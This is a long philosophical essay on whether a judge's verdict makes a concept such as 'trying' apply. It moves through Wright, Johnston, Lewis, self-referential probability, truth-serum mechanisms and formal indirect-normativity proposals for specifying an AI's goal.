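Enough bad rulings can also change which game is being played. If the scorer ignores the scoring rule for most of the season and the players accept the results, they are no longer playing cricket. A few careless answers from Ana don't change what the council is counting. But if she passes every robot with painted eyes, and the council keeps accepting her answers after it finds out, it is now counting whichever robots she chooses to pass, as in scorer's discretion.

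Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that Hart's distinction leads to a contradiction, because it would sometimes be legally correct to do what is not legally correct. For example, the players would be right to add the drunk scorer's run to the total, although there was no run under the scoring rule. Kristan tests three solutions and concludes that none supports the distinction.

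The contradiction looks less serious if we ask who has to do what. The scoring rule governs what the scorer writes, and the rule about finality governs what everyone else does with it. So the clerk can be right to count a film that Ana was wrong to pass. The case is more awkward if Ana is also the clerk and notices her mistake before she counts, since she then has to count a film she knows she should have rejected. But even then she is following two instructions about two different acts. We still need a reason to want a rule that makes mistakes count, and Hart's answer is that we accept this in order to settle disputes quickly.

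### Who uses the definition

The council can now tell Ana to ignore the definition, ask herself whether the robot was trying in the ordinary sense, and write down what she thinks. Only the clerk, Ben and the people who read the yearly count need the definition. If the council writes its own term as "Trying", with a capital letter, then under the rule a robot was Trying if and only if Ana reports that it was trying. The definition isn't circular, because the two words are different.

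This reply works, but it seems to concede that the ordinary concept came first. To test this, suppose that Ana retires and the council gives her job to Carl, who never learned the word "trying". He gets the definition and a complete set of Ana's films and answers. He might become very good at predicting her answers, perhaps better than Ben. The council then shows Ana and Carl the log from a film she had answered yes to, which shows that the obstacle sensor was off. Ana says that she was wrong. Carl has no reason to say this, because Ana did say yes, and her answer was all he was predicting. If he has noticed that she changes her mind when she sees logs, he can predict that too, but he doesn't know why she does it.

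Unlike Carl, Ana has the ordinary concept. She could do her job before the council wrote its definition, and nobody could do it from the definition alone. So anyone who gives this reply concedes that the ordinary concept came first.

This is harmless for the experimenter and the council, but not for the philosopher who says that trying consists in Ana's saying so. If Ana is applying a concept she already had, the philosopher needs to explain what that concept is, and Ana can't be relying on the definition "whatever Ana says is trying".

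The philosopher can fairly point out that Ana doesn't have to consult a rule in her head. Hart observes that people often move a chess piece or stop at a red light without thinking about the rules. A chess player differs from a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square because the player would cite the rule to defend the move if challenged, and would criticise moves that broke it. So Ana may see that the robot is trying without using a definition. The philosopher can still claim that the facts about trying depend in some way on responses like hers, but these responses have to include her corrections and her reasons as well as the "yes" on the card.

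### Forecasts that settle themselves

Suppose the council rejects this reply and wants Ana to use its definition directly. It prints a new card with the question "How likely is it that this film will count?" A film counts if the credence she writes is above one half. Her answer is now her credence in an event E that happens exactly when she writes a credence above one half in E.

If she writes 1, the film counts, and if she writes 0, it doesn't, so her forecast is accurate either way. Nothing in the film gives her a reason to choose one number over the other, and she can answer without watching it.

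Now suppose a printing error reverses the rule, so that the film counts if her stated credence is 0.5 or less and doesn't count if it is higher. Any number she writes will differ from the outcome by at least one half, so no definite report is accurate. The table shows what she would earn under the quadratic scoring rule, which gives her 1 minus the squared gap between her report and the outcome.

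| Ana writes | Score if the film counts when she writes more than 0.5 | Score if it counts when she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the first rule, she scores equally well by writing 0 or 1, so she has an incentive to choose an extreme but no reason to prefer either one. Under the reversed rule, she scores best by writing 0.5. But she knows that the film will count if she writes 0.5, so her own credence that it will count is then 1, and she is rewarded for stating a number she doesn't believe. The proof that honest reporting is best assumed that her report had no effect on the event, but here her report determines whether the film counts.

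Ana could try to restore consistency by tossing a coin and writing 0.49 for heads and 0.51 for tails. Before the toss, she and Ben can both give the film a probability of one half under the reversed rule, and both will be right. But the consistency ends when the coin lands, because Ana then knows which number she has to write, and so whether the film will count. Either number also gives her a score of 0.74, slightly less than she would get by writing 0.5.

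A small error in how the council reads her credence works better. Suppose a machine measures it with an error of up to 0.01 in either direction, all equally likely. Under the reversed rule, the film counts if the machine's reading is 0.5 or lower. If her credence is 0.495, the film has a 75% chance of counting, and if it is 0.505, the chance is 25%. At 0.5 the chance is exactly 50%, so 0.5 is now accurate. If we score the credence itself, 0.5 also has the highest expected score, 0.75. The error helps because the chance that the film counts now falls gradually from 1 to 0 as her credence rises, instead of jumping, so at some point the chance must equal her credence.

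Under the first rule, the same machine makes 0.5 accurate too, but 0 and 1 are still accurate, so there are three consistent answers instead of two. The imprecision ensures that a consistent answer exists, but it doesn't determine which one Ana should give.

### A probability function that refers to itself

The reversed rule is a relative of the liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". If the liar is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Alfred Tarski used the same idea to prove that arithmetic can't define its own truth. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program (2026)* states the theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences in that language. We could use such a formula to construct a liar.

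Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found in 2013 that probability leaves a way out. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that introduces their result, quotes their claim that although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain its own "subjective probability" function. They require the function P to know its own values approximately. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

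if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Let E be the sentence "The probability of E is not above one half". If P(E) were below one half, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact, and E follows from it, so P(E) would be 1. If P(E) were above one half, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact, which makes E false, so P(E) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(E) is exactly one half.

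The function assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(E) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and does the same for any narrower range around one half. But it assigns a probability of only one half to the claim that P(E) is not above one half. This tiny imprecision about its own value prevents the contradiction, as the machine's error did for Ana.

The opposite sentence, "This sentence's probability is above one half", corresponds to the council's first rule. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* looks for a way to analyse such "truth-teller" sentences. The requirement on P alone doesn't determine their probabilities, since it allows 0, one half and 1. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* develops another approach, in which a sentence's probability may be specified only as lying somewhere from 0 to 1. Under the reversed rule, that would mean leaving Ana's card blank.

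The 2013 result proves that a suitable function exists, but doesn't show how to compute one. It also requires P to give some sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If a probability function gave probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, "has probability 1" would define truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses Tarski's theorem to prove that no such function can be defined within arithmetic.

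The repair works better for the credence in Ana's head than for the number on her card because, like most people, she probably doesn't know her credence to three decimal places, but she can read exactly what she has written. The council would therefore do better not to ask her about events that her own answer decides. That includes the earlier case, in which it scores her stated credence that a robot was trying by comparing it with her own later yes or no.

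### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

If Ana's answer alone can't determine her score, and nobody knows whether the robot was trying, the council can compare her answer with the other judges' answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a way to do this, called the peer-prediction method. It uses Ana's answer to forecast Ben's and pays her according to how good the forecast is.

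Suppose everyone knows from past films that Ben says yes 80% of the time when Ana thinks a robot was trying, and 30% of the time when she thinks it wasn't. If Ana says yes, the council enters a forecast of 0.8 that Ben will say yes, and if she says no, it enters 0.3. It then gives her the quadratic score for that forecast. If she thinks the robot was trying, her expected score is 0.84 for saying yes and 0.59 for saying no. If she thinks it wasn't, her expected score is 0.79 for saying no and 0.54 for saying yes. So she does best to report what she thinks, as long as Ben is doing the same.

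But if Ben says yes to everything, Ana earns 0.96 by doing the same. That is more than she can expect if they are both honest, so they have a reason to agree to always say yes and stop watching the films. The council also has to know the 80% and the 30% beforehand, which is hard for a concept like trying.

Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, doesn't require the council to know these figures. Each judge gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the judges will give each answer. The main part of her score is

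log (actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share for that answer),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns points if it is more common than the judges predicted. Judges also get points for accurate predictions.

Suppose there are 100 judges. The 80 who say yes each predict that 80% will say yes, and the 20 who say no each predict that 30% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is about 66%, so each yes scores log(0.80/0.66), or about 0.20. For no, the geometric mean is about 26% and the actual share is 20%, so each no scores about −0.25.

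The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If Ana thinks the robot was trying, she will expect "yes" to be a more common answer than judges who disagree with her expect. So she should think "yes" is the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that a judge does best by answering honestly if she believes that the others are honest and that they predict the answers perfectly, given what they know. Judges who have never heard of the method may not believe this, and the proof also assumes that the group is large and shares the same background beliefs.

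The method can favour a minority, so it doesn't simply reward agreement. Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used the same idea to choose an answer for a whole group. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, and those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but both groups expect most people to say yes. Suppose 65% say yes when the average prediction was 75%. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it, which is correct. MIT's page on this research, *Bayesian Truth Serum*, lists projects on artistic judgements, chess and medical diagnoses. *Collective Revelation* describes another mechanism, which aims to reward honesty without a known outcome and to adjust for some experts being better informed.

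This could help the council if a few of its judges had read the robot's log. They would say no while expecting the others to say yes, so "no" might be surprisingly popular. But if the painted eyes fool all 100 judges, and they all expect each other to say yes, then the actual and predicted shares of yes answers are both 100% and everybody scores log(1) = 0. The council would have 100 honest reports and no sign that anything was wrong. The method tries to get judges to say what they think, and they can do this while being wrong about the robot.

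The truth serum also doesn't determine what the question means. Suppose all the judges swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions. Each actual share would still be compared with the same predicted share, so every judge would get the same score. The judges use "yes" for robots that try, rather than for robots that don't, because they learned the word "trying" before the council started paying them.

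## Does the judge's verdict make the concept apply, or only track it?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks acts are pious because the gods love them, and Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. A list of the acts the gods love wouldn't settle the argument, because both men expect it to match the list of pious acts.

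The philosopher who says that a robot's trying just consists in Ana saying it is trying is like Euthyphro, while the experimenter who uses her answers to detect trying is like Socrates. Suppose Ana has learned to read the robots' logs and no longer makes mistakes. They will then agree about every film, but still disagree about whether her answer makes it true that a robot was trying or only detects it.

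Crispin Wright developed a test for telling such cases apart, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out step by step. He starts from what he calls the Basic Equation:

x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.

Here F is a quality, such as being red, and S is the person judging. If S's judgements determine which things are F, Wright calls them extension-determining and the concept judgement-dependent. If they only detect facts that were already there, he calls them extension-tracking. Judgement-dependence is one kind of response-dependence, a broader category in which the response can also be a feeling or sensation. For example, whether a smell is nauseating plausibly depends on whether it makes people feel sick.

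Euthyphro can accept that the gods have reasons for loving the acts they love. Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, separates three questions about properties like blameworthiness: what it is to have the property, what makes a thing have it, and why those features do so. Euthyphro and Socrates could agree that returning a lost purse is pious because it is honest. They would disagree about why honesty makes an act pious. Euthyphro would say that it does because the gods love honest acts.

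### Wright's four conditions

Wright's main examples are red and square. Philosophers since Locke have usually thought that colour depends on how things look to people and that shape doesn't, so a good test should separate the two.

Wright counts a judgement of colour only if S is well placed to make it, since S may be colour-blind or standing in the dark. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. S must have normal eyesight, pay attention, think clearly and understand the colour word. She must also have no doubt that all these requirements are met. Wright then sets four conditions that the equation must meet before we can conclude that S's judgements determine the colour.

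The apriority condition is that anyone who understands the concept can know by reflection alone that the equation is true. Red seems to meet it. If you understand the word, you know that whatever normal people judge to be red in good light is red, though you still have to look at a particular tomato to learn its colour. Square doesn't meet it, because people trust measurement over sight. If a tabletop looks square to everybody who walks round it but measures 100 centimetres by 90, they will conclude that it isn't square. Careful looking usually agrees with measuring, but Wright calls this a "deep fact of experience", which nobody could have known just by understanding the word "square".

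Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, doubts that even the equation for red can be known by reflection alone. He can see how it could be if the concept of red were just the concept of a power to look a certain way. But "red" appears on both sides of Wright's equation, so it can't spell out what the concept is. Yates suspects that all such circular equations need evidence, and would prefer to state the theory directly as a claim about what colours are.

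The substantiality condition rules out empty equations, whose conditions guarantee that the judge is right. Without it, we could make the equation for square knowable by reflection by writing that a thing is square if and only if it looks square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions that allow them to do so. We could write a true equation of this kind for anything. For example, the number of stars is even if and only if Ana judges that it is, under whatever conditions make her right. We would have to count the stars to find out whether she is in those conditions, and the equation would hold whether or not her judgement determined anything.

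Choosing special judges has the same effect as choosing special conditions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines perfect "squareness-detectors", beings that perceive all and only square things as square. Squareness then matches their responses exactly, although it is a standard example of a quality that doesn't depend on anyone's responses. He suggests allowing only existing beings, or only humans, as judges. Wright's conditions for colour pass because we can check the light and S's eyesight without knowing the colour of the tomato. His conditions for shape, such as a plain view from enough different positions, are fairly substantial too, so square has to fail on other grounds.

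The independence condition requires that the conditions for judging not presuppose any facts about whether x is F. One look is usually enough to judge colour. But a square table looks like a trapezium from most places in a room, so S has to walk round it, and we have to assume that its shape doesn't change while she walks, which presupposes that it has a shape before she has judged it. Wright suggests placing several observers round the table and asking them all at the same moment. Square may then meet the independence condition, but it still fails the a priority condition because of the tape measure.

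Wright does require S to have the concept of red already. He says this is harmless because he is only trying to find out how judgements and colours are related, not to explain the concept in other terms. Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependent", objected. According to *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and & self-knowledge* (2004), he asked how a belief that something is red could determine which things are red. If the belief has a content, something already determines which things it is true of, and if it has none, it can't determine anything. Johnston's solution is either to describe the response without using the concept, or to accept that colours and judgements depend on each other. Describing the response is feasible for red, because we can point to the sensation that people have when they look at ripe tomatoes, but there is no obvious sensation of seeing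 something try.

An equation may pass these tests for some reason other than that the judgements determine the concept's extension. Anyone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and we can know this by reflection. But a toothache doesn't consist in judging that one has a toothache. The match holds because people feel their own pains directly. Wright's extremal condition therefore requires that there be no better explanation than that the judgements determine the extension. He thinks red meets this condition. Square has already failed the earlier tests, and evolution plausibly gave people eyes that detect shapes, which would explain why their visual judgements match tape measurements.

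One could say the same about colour, because eyes that detect ripe fruit are useful too. Wright's best answer is probably that evolution might explain why our judgements match a feature of fruit, but not how we can know by reflection that they match the colour. This answer depends on the claim that we can know this by reflection, which Yates disputes.

### The chameleon

Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Under the Basic Equation, it is red if and only if S would judge it to be red in good conditions. Good conditions include light, but if we turned on the lamp, the chameleon would turn green to match the carpet, and S would correctly judge it to be green. The equation therefore wrongly implies that the chameleon in the dark is not red.

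People can be like this too. Dora, a former actress, is shy except when she has an audience. A psychologist would have to watch her for an evening to judge whether she is shy, but being watched would make her charming to everyone, and he would correctly report that she wasn't shy. Tonight nobody is watching her, and she is shy enough to be hiding in the kitchen.

The problem affects all definitions based on what would happen in a test. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a sorcerer who owns a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck. In another case, borrowed from Saul Kripke, a shade of yellow instantly kills anyone who sees it, so the test kills the judge and leaves the colour unchanged.

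Wright's repair is to move the conditions to the front, which gives what he calls a provisional equation:

If conditions are good, then x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.

With the lamp on, the chameleon is green and S judges that it is green, so the equation holds. The equation does not settle what colour the chameleon was in the dark, what colour a tomato is when nobody is looking at it, or whether Dora is shy tonight. The philosopher wanted to know what being red consists in, but the repaired equation covers only things that somebody is currently looking at in good light.

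We could fill the gap by adapting Lewis's treatment of the glass. He looks for a property that would cause the glass to break if the glass were struck and kept that property. In the dark, the chameleon's skin has some chemical state that would lead S to judge the chameleon red if that state stayed the same when the lamp came on, so the chameleon is red. But we have to describe this as a chemical state of the skin, because saying "if its colour stayed the same" would presuppose the colour and violate the independence condition. For Dora, it is much less clear what we should imagine staying the same, other than her shyness.

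The repair also doesn't help if the judgement causes the change. Suppose Dora stays shy while the psychologist watches, but relaxes as soon as anyone recognises that she is shy. Even under good conditions, she is no longer shy by the time he judges that she is. We could treat his judgement as about the moment before he reached it, but the equation would then also need a rule about timing.

### Johnston, Lewis and Pettit

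Philosophers who think that some concepts depend on people's responses disagree about what that dependence is. Smith, Lewis and Johnston discussed their ideas at length before publishing the three papers in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), and they still didn't fully agree.

Johnston defined a response-dependent concept as one that is interdependent with concepts of people's responses under specified conditions. In a later version, calling red response-dependent means that being red is the disposition to look red to standard perceivers in standard conditions. If this is right, Euthyphro's answer is correct for colours, because being red consists in a power to affect us.

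David Lewis applied the idea to value in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, a reprint). He counts something as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The response is an attitude, so S doesn't need to judge that the thing is a value, and Johnston's worry about content doesn't arise in the same way. People can be wrong about values, since they can be wrong about what they would value under ideal conditions. Lewis still has to say what valuing is, which things can be values, what the ideal conditions are, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is necessary. Anyone who defines trying by a judge's response has to answer much the same questions.

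Philip Pettit starts from how people learn the word "red". Someone shows them red things, and they find that they respond to other red things in the same way. When they disagree, they look for something that could explain it, such as a coloured lamp, and discount judgements made under it. Normal conditions are the ones they have no such reason to discount. The concept of red then picks out whatever property causes red sensations in normal conditions, and this could be a feature of surfaces that would exist even if there were no people. So Pettit can agree with Euthyphro that people's responses give the word its meaning, and also with Socrates that people judge tomatoes red because they are red.

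Pettit also says that the equation is for theorists, and that ordinary speakers don't need to know it. This fits Ana better than a definition on a card does. When she sees the log and withdraws her yes, she is doing what Pettit describes without having learned it from a formula.

### If people's responses changed

Suppose surgeons swap everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If grass is green because it looks green to normal people, it seems that the grass will be red tomorrow, although nothing has happened to it. Many people find this hard to accept, and the same kind of conclusion about morality is even harder to accept. Simon Blackburn objects that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this wouldn't make it permissible, and the right description would be that "everybody has deteriorated".

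The usual solution is to fix the definition to people's actual responses, which philosophers call rigidifying it. Peter Railton proposes that something is red if it gives a visual impression of redness to normal humans as they actually are, in actual normal circumstances. The surgery then doesn't change the grass's colour, because the definition depends on how the grass would look to people with our eyes. Wright says much the same about colour. Another option is to define what is red or good separately for each population.

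| Whose responses count | Grass after the surgery | Cruelty to animals after everyone approves of it |
|---|---|---|
| Those of people at the time | Red | Good |
| Ours as they are now | Green | Bad |
| Those of each population | Green for us, red for them | Bad for us, good for them |

Fixing the definition does stop the facts from changing with the responses, but the word "actual" doesn't fully fix it. The word excludes people who might have existed with different eyes, but if the surgery really takes place next year, the altered people will be actual too. Vallentyne therefore fixes the time as well as the judges and their circumstances.

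He then argues that such a definition gives up what made the theory attractive. In his analogy, we identify water as the stuff that flows in our rivers, but being water is being H₂O, and that would still be true if our rivers contained something else. Similarly, if we fix "wrong" to our present disapproval, and all we disapprove of is failing to maximise happiness, then being wrong just is failing to maximise happiness. An act could have that property in a world where nobody disapproved of anything. Socrates was therefore right, because our responses helped us find the property but aren't part of it.

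This argument assumes that two properties are identical if nothing could have one without the other, which Vallentyne says is part of how he understands properties. Smith distinguishes a property from whatever makes things have it. Having acted wrongly from ill will may make a person blameworthy, but it is not the same property as being blameworthy, which is being worthy of blame. That seems right as an account of the word. But it leaves the responses little role, because under a fixed definition no future change in them could alter which acts are wrong.

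Fixing the definition also makes it look arbitrary. If our attitudes had been different, we would have fixed the word to those instead, with as much justification. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would then have been values.

It can also make disagreement impossible. In a case that Yates takes from Sean Holland, people on Earth approve only of acts done from duty, and people on another planet approve only of acts with good consequences. If each group fixes "good" to its own responses, the two groups are using different concepts and can't contradict each other, just as Ana and Ben couldn't if each judge had a separate concept of trying. Mark LeBar replies that we can ignore the aliens' judgements if their different psychology doesn't justify them, and that we would be chauvinistic to insist on ours if it does.

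Railton fixes colours but not moral values. He imagines future people who reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. One of them, Ed, shares a taxi with Bill and Ethan. Ed was cloned from Ethan, but neither of them knows it, and Ed would enjoy talking to Bill more. By our standards, talking to his relative might be better for him, but Railton expects us to agree that talking to Bill is better for Ed. He concludes that "good" works more like "bitter", since the same drink can be bitter to one person and sweet to another. Yates isn't troubled even by red grass, but he is less sure about cruelty.

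Which option is best therefore depends on the concept, and all of them need some agreement among the judges. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, warns that if something must elicit a certain response in everybody to count as a value, and people respond differently, there may be no values. The alternative may be to fragment value in an objectionable way. Vallentyne, however, accepts that some acts may be neither permissible nor impermissible because the judges are divided, as long as there aren't too many such acts.

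The council could tie its definition to Ana's dispositions on 1 January. Like collecting her reports early, this would guard against the charming engineer but not against the painted eyes. It would also cover new films, but to judge one made in June, the council would have to work out what she would have said in January about a film she hadn't seen.

### "We judge it red because it is red"

Johnston later argued that our ordinary concept of red isn't response-dependent in this way, because if it were, ordinary explanations would fail. A tomato is disposed to look red to normal people because it is red. If "it is red" is equivalent to "it is disposed to look red to normal people", and we can know this by reflection, we should be able to replace the first phrase with the second. We then get "the tomato is disposed to look red to normal people because it is disposed to look red to normal people",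 which explains nothing.

The argument has little force for concepts like "nauseating". "The smell nauseates people because it is nauseating" was never much of an explanation, so we lose little by giving a response-dependent account of the concept. But "Ana said yes because the robot was trying to avoid the dog" does seem informative, and we could contrast it with "she said yes because the sun was in her eyes". If trying consists in her saying yes, the first explanation becomes "she said yes because she said yes".

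Alexander Miller replies that swapping the phrases is legitimate only if they have the same content, which a response-dependence theorist needn't claim. An example from geometry gives this some support. A triangle has three equal angles because it has three equal sides, and swapping the phrases would ruin that explanation, even though the two properties necessarily go together. This isn't a direct counterexample to Johnston's principle, though, because the principle covers only empirical explanations. Yates thinks Miller's reply misses the point. He argues that if we can know the equation by reflection at all, that must be because its two sides express the same concept.

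Peter Menzies and Pettit reply that "Why is the tomato disposed to look red?" can mean two things. It can mean "Why does the tomato have this disposition?", and then "because it is disposed to look red" is no answer. It can also mean "Why does the tomato look red when someone sees it?" Then it is informative to answer that the tomato is disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions, because this rules out a red lamp or unusual eyesight. We likewise say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Johnston answers that perceiving colours requires the stronger kind of explanation, in which redness explains the disposition itself.

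Even the weaker explanation works only if dispositions can cause things, and Yates isn't sure they can. If a thing with the disposition must look red whenever the conditions are right, the disposition and the thing's looking red may be too closely connected to be cause and effect. *Finkish Dispositions* mentions a view on which a disposition is its physical basis, such as the structure that makes a glass break. On this view dispositions can be causes, but fragility is one property in a wine glass and probably another in a biscuit, and red may be different properties in tomatoes and traffic lights. The view also brings back Vallentyne's conclusion, because a surface structure doesn't consist in anybody's response.

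Menzies and Pettit's reply helps a philosopher who defines trying by what people like Ana are disposed to say in good conditions. On that definition, "Ana said yes because the robot was trying" means that her yes wasn't a slip or an effect of the sun. The reply doesn't help if trying consists only in the answer she actually gave.

### Is an agent

We can now put "is an agent" into Wright's provisional equation:

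If conditions are good, then x is an agent if and only if S judges that x is an agent.

Suppose S must watch x for an hour in varied surroundings, read its log, pay attention and understand the word "agent". The equation seems to fail the a priority condition for the same reason as the one for "square". A robot may convince every observer for an hour, then drive the same curve past an empty drain or turn out to be steered by a person with a remote control. People would trust these discoveries over the observers' verdicts, as they trust a tape measure over the eye. So we need evidence to know that judges in these conditions are right about agents.

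Adding the drain test and a search for remote controls to the conditions would always leave another possibility to exclude, and if we add "and anything else that bears on whether x is an agent", the equation becomes empty. Wright found the same problem with the moral judgement that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. S has to know Jones's motives and the consequences of the remark, but she also has to be a morally suitable judge, and we can't check that without making moral judgements. Similarly, if we required S to be a good judge of agents, we would need to know which things are agents before we could select her.

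The independence condition also causes trouble. Agency is even harder to see at a glance than shape, because pursuing an aim takes time, so it wouldn't be enough to place ten observers round the robot at one moment. If S watches for an hour, we have to assume that nobody takes over the controls during that time. We could avoid this assumption by asking only whether x was an agent over the whole hour. But some robots may be like the chameleon, and steer round dogs only when their cameras detect an inspector.

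A more serious difficulty is that S has to judge attentively and on the evidence, which presumably only an agent can do. The equation therefore seems to presuppose that S is an agent, whereas a similar equation for "red" wouldn't presuppose that the judge is red. Alex Byrne makes a related objection to defining belief by an interpreter's judgements. The philosopher could restrict the equation to robots and explain human agency in some other way, but then she would have to say why "agent" means the same in both cases.

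The extremal condition would be hard to meet even if the others held. One explanation of why we often recognise agents is that our ancestors needed to notice predators and rivals, and this is at least as good as the explanation that our judgements make things agents.

Agency may also come in degrees that a yes or no can't express. A similar dispute concerns the view that moral responsibility depends on whether attitudes such as blame are appropriate. Shawn Wang's "Granularity Challenge" is that people can be slightly more or less responsible, while the attitudes may be too coarse to reflect small differences. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* argues that the attitudes are fine-grained enough. Asking Ana for her credence wouldn't capture degrees of agency, because a credence measures how confident she is that something is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

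Wright thinks moral qualities fail his test but aren't like shapes either. A thing's shape affects much else about it, such as whether it rolls, what it fits into and how it feels in the hand, and Wright finds no such variety in the effects of moral qualities. Agency seems closer to shape in this respect. If a robot is trying to reach a door, we can predict that it will take another route when we block the first, wait if the door is locked and stop searching once it is through. We can check each of these predictions without asking Ana.

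## How can a definition refer to an answer nobody has given?

The council's rule names Ana, so the council needs her answer about every film, whereas a researcher can block a robot's route without asking her. Suppose the rule depends on what she was disposed to say on 1 January, and a new film arrives in June. "What would Ana have said about this film on 1 January?" is a counterfactual query. Nobody ever asked her, but the rule defines the answer as what she would have said.

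Using a hypothetical judge instead of a real one has other advantages. The real Ana gets tired, has ten minutes for each film, and may have been swayed by lunch with the charming engineer. The hypothetical Ana can have a month for each film, every log she asks for, and no social contact with the engineer.

AI researchers have a similar reason when they want to give a system a goal. They can't write down what is good, and any real person they ask may be wrong about it. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes an approach that specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal for AI debate, gives a version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He defines the utility of a possible world w as

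U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano then applies the same definition to actions instead of worlds. Someone who uses U still has to say how an AI should work out which worlds an action might lead to, and with what probabilities. If the hypothetical judge rates the action itself, she can settle those questions too, but she then has to understand the action's consequences, which may be hard. He replies that she only needs to be as wise as the AI, because benefits the AI can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice.

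### What the definer has to choose

When the council asks the real Ana about a film, nobody has to choose her mood or the hour at which she watches it. For a hypothetical Ana, the council has to specify both, along with whether it means Ana in January or in June, what is on her card, how long she has, and whether she has seen the log. It also has to specify whose judgement matters. One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a village fool would be no use as the judge, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would be good enough.

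Some of these choices only look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of Christiano's proposal, gives the example of hunger. Hungry people may be less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of a model of a moral judge. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of what makes people care about each other. Perhaps the model should get hungry but never decide anything until it has eaten. The post argues that every such choice is a choice about values, and that each one could greatly change the model's conclusions after centuries of reflection.

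The council then has to define "would say" mathematically. Earlier we treated a judge as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. If Ana judged two hundred films in January, we have some evidence about the function's values for those films. But for any other film, functions that fit her record can assign very different probabilities to "yes". The definition therefore needs a rule for extending her recorded answers to questions she didn't answer.

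### A person and an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) used the simplest model of a person as his rule. As far as he knew, the result was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

The construction starts with records of a particular person, such as brain scans or everything she sees and does while she sits in a closed room. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later described the model as the simplest one consistent with her observed inputs and outputs. Simplicity is usually measured here by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Suppose two programs reproduce Ana's January answers. One is a list of two hundred yeses and noes, which contains no answer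 for film 201. The other works out each answer from what happens in the film. If the second program is shorter, it is the model the definition refers to, and it also gives an answer for film 201.

Christiano then connects the model, H, to an idealised computer, T, with no limits on its speed or memory. T is a mathematical object, and a definition of Python with unlimited memory would specify it. H can type programs into T and read the results. It can use T to create pleasant surroundings and simulated colleagues, and then work out what should be done, with no time limit.

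The AI's goal depends on what H finally outputs. Christiano said in the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the idea, that H would probably output a single number rather than a set of values. The AI would try to make this number as large as possible. It can affect the number because H is free to simulate the AI and let the number depend on what the AI does.

Nobody has to build H or T. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is precise although nobody could count them. The AI only has to reason about what H would output. An AI that knows even a little about people can expect H to give torture a low number.

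The definition also has to cover the case where H never answers. H might start a program that never stops and wait for it forever. A rule that cuts off any program after a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run calculations of any length, so he accepted that no safeguard could be complete.

### Replacing a question that somebody did ask

Leake and Persson, who worked at the research group Orthogonal, use a different rule in their question-answer counterfactual interval. A computer sends somebody a file of random text. She spends a day with it and sends back a reply. The definition refers to the reply she would have sent if the file had contained something else. The "interval" is the time between the file and the reply.

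Suppose Ana opened such a file on 1 January, found gibberish in it and wrote a reply. In June, the council can define her answer about the new film as what she would have written if the file had contained that film and the usual question.

The mathematics has four steps. The first is a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible world and gives more weight to simpler ones. A world here is a starting state plus the rules for how it develops.

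Next, it looks for Ana's file in each world. It searches for pairs of programs. The first program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts them back together. The second must also work with any other file of the same length in its place. A pair gets more "mass" if the programs are short and fast, and if the altered world shares much of its past with the original one. The masses in a world typically add up to far less than 1, and their total measures how well the search has found the file there.

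The third step replaces the file and continues the altered world from there. The last step is to search what follows for Ana's reply. Data counts as her reply only if it starts with a long code computed from the reply and the new question, so unrelated data is very unlikely to match. The result is a distribution over the replies she might have given.

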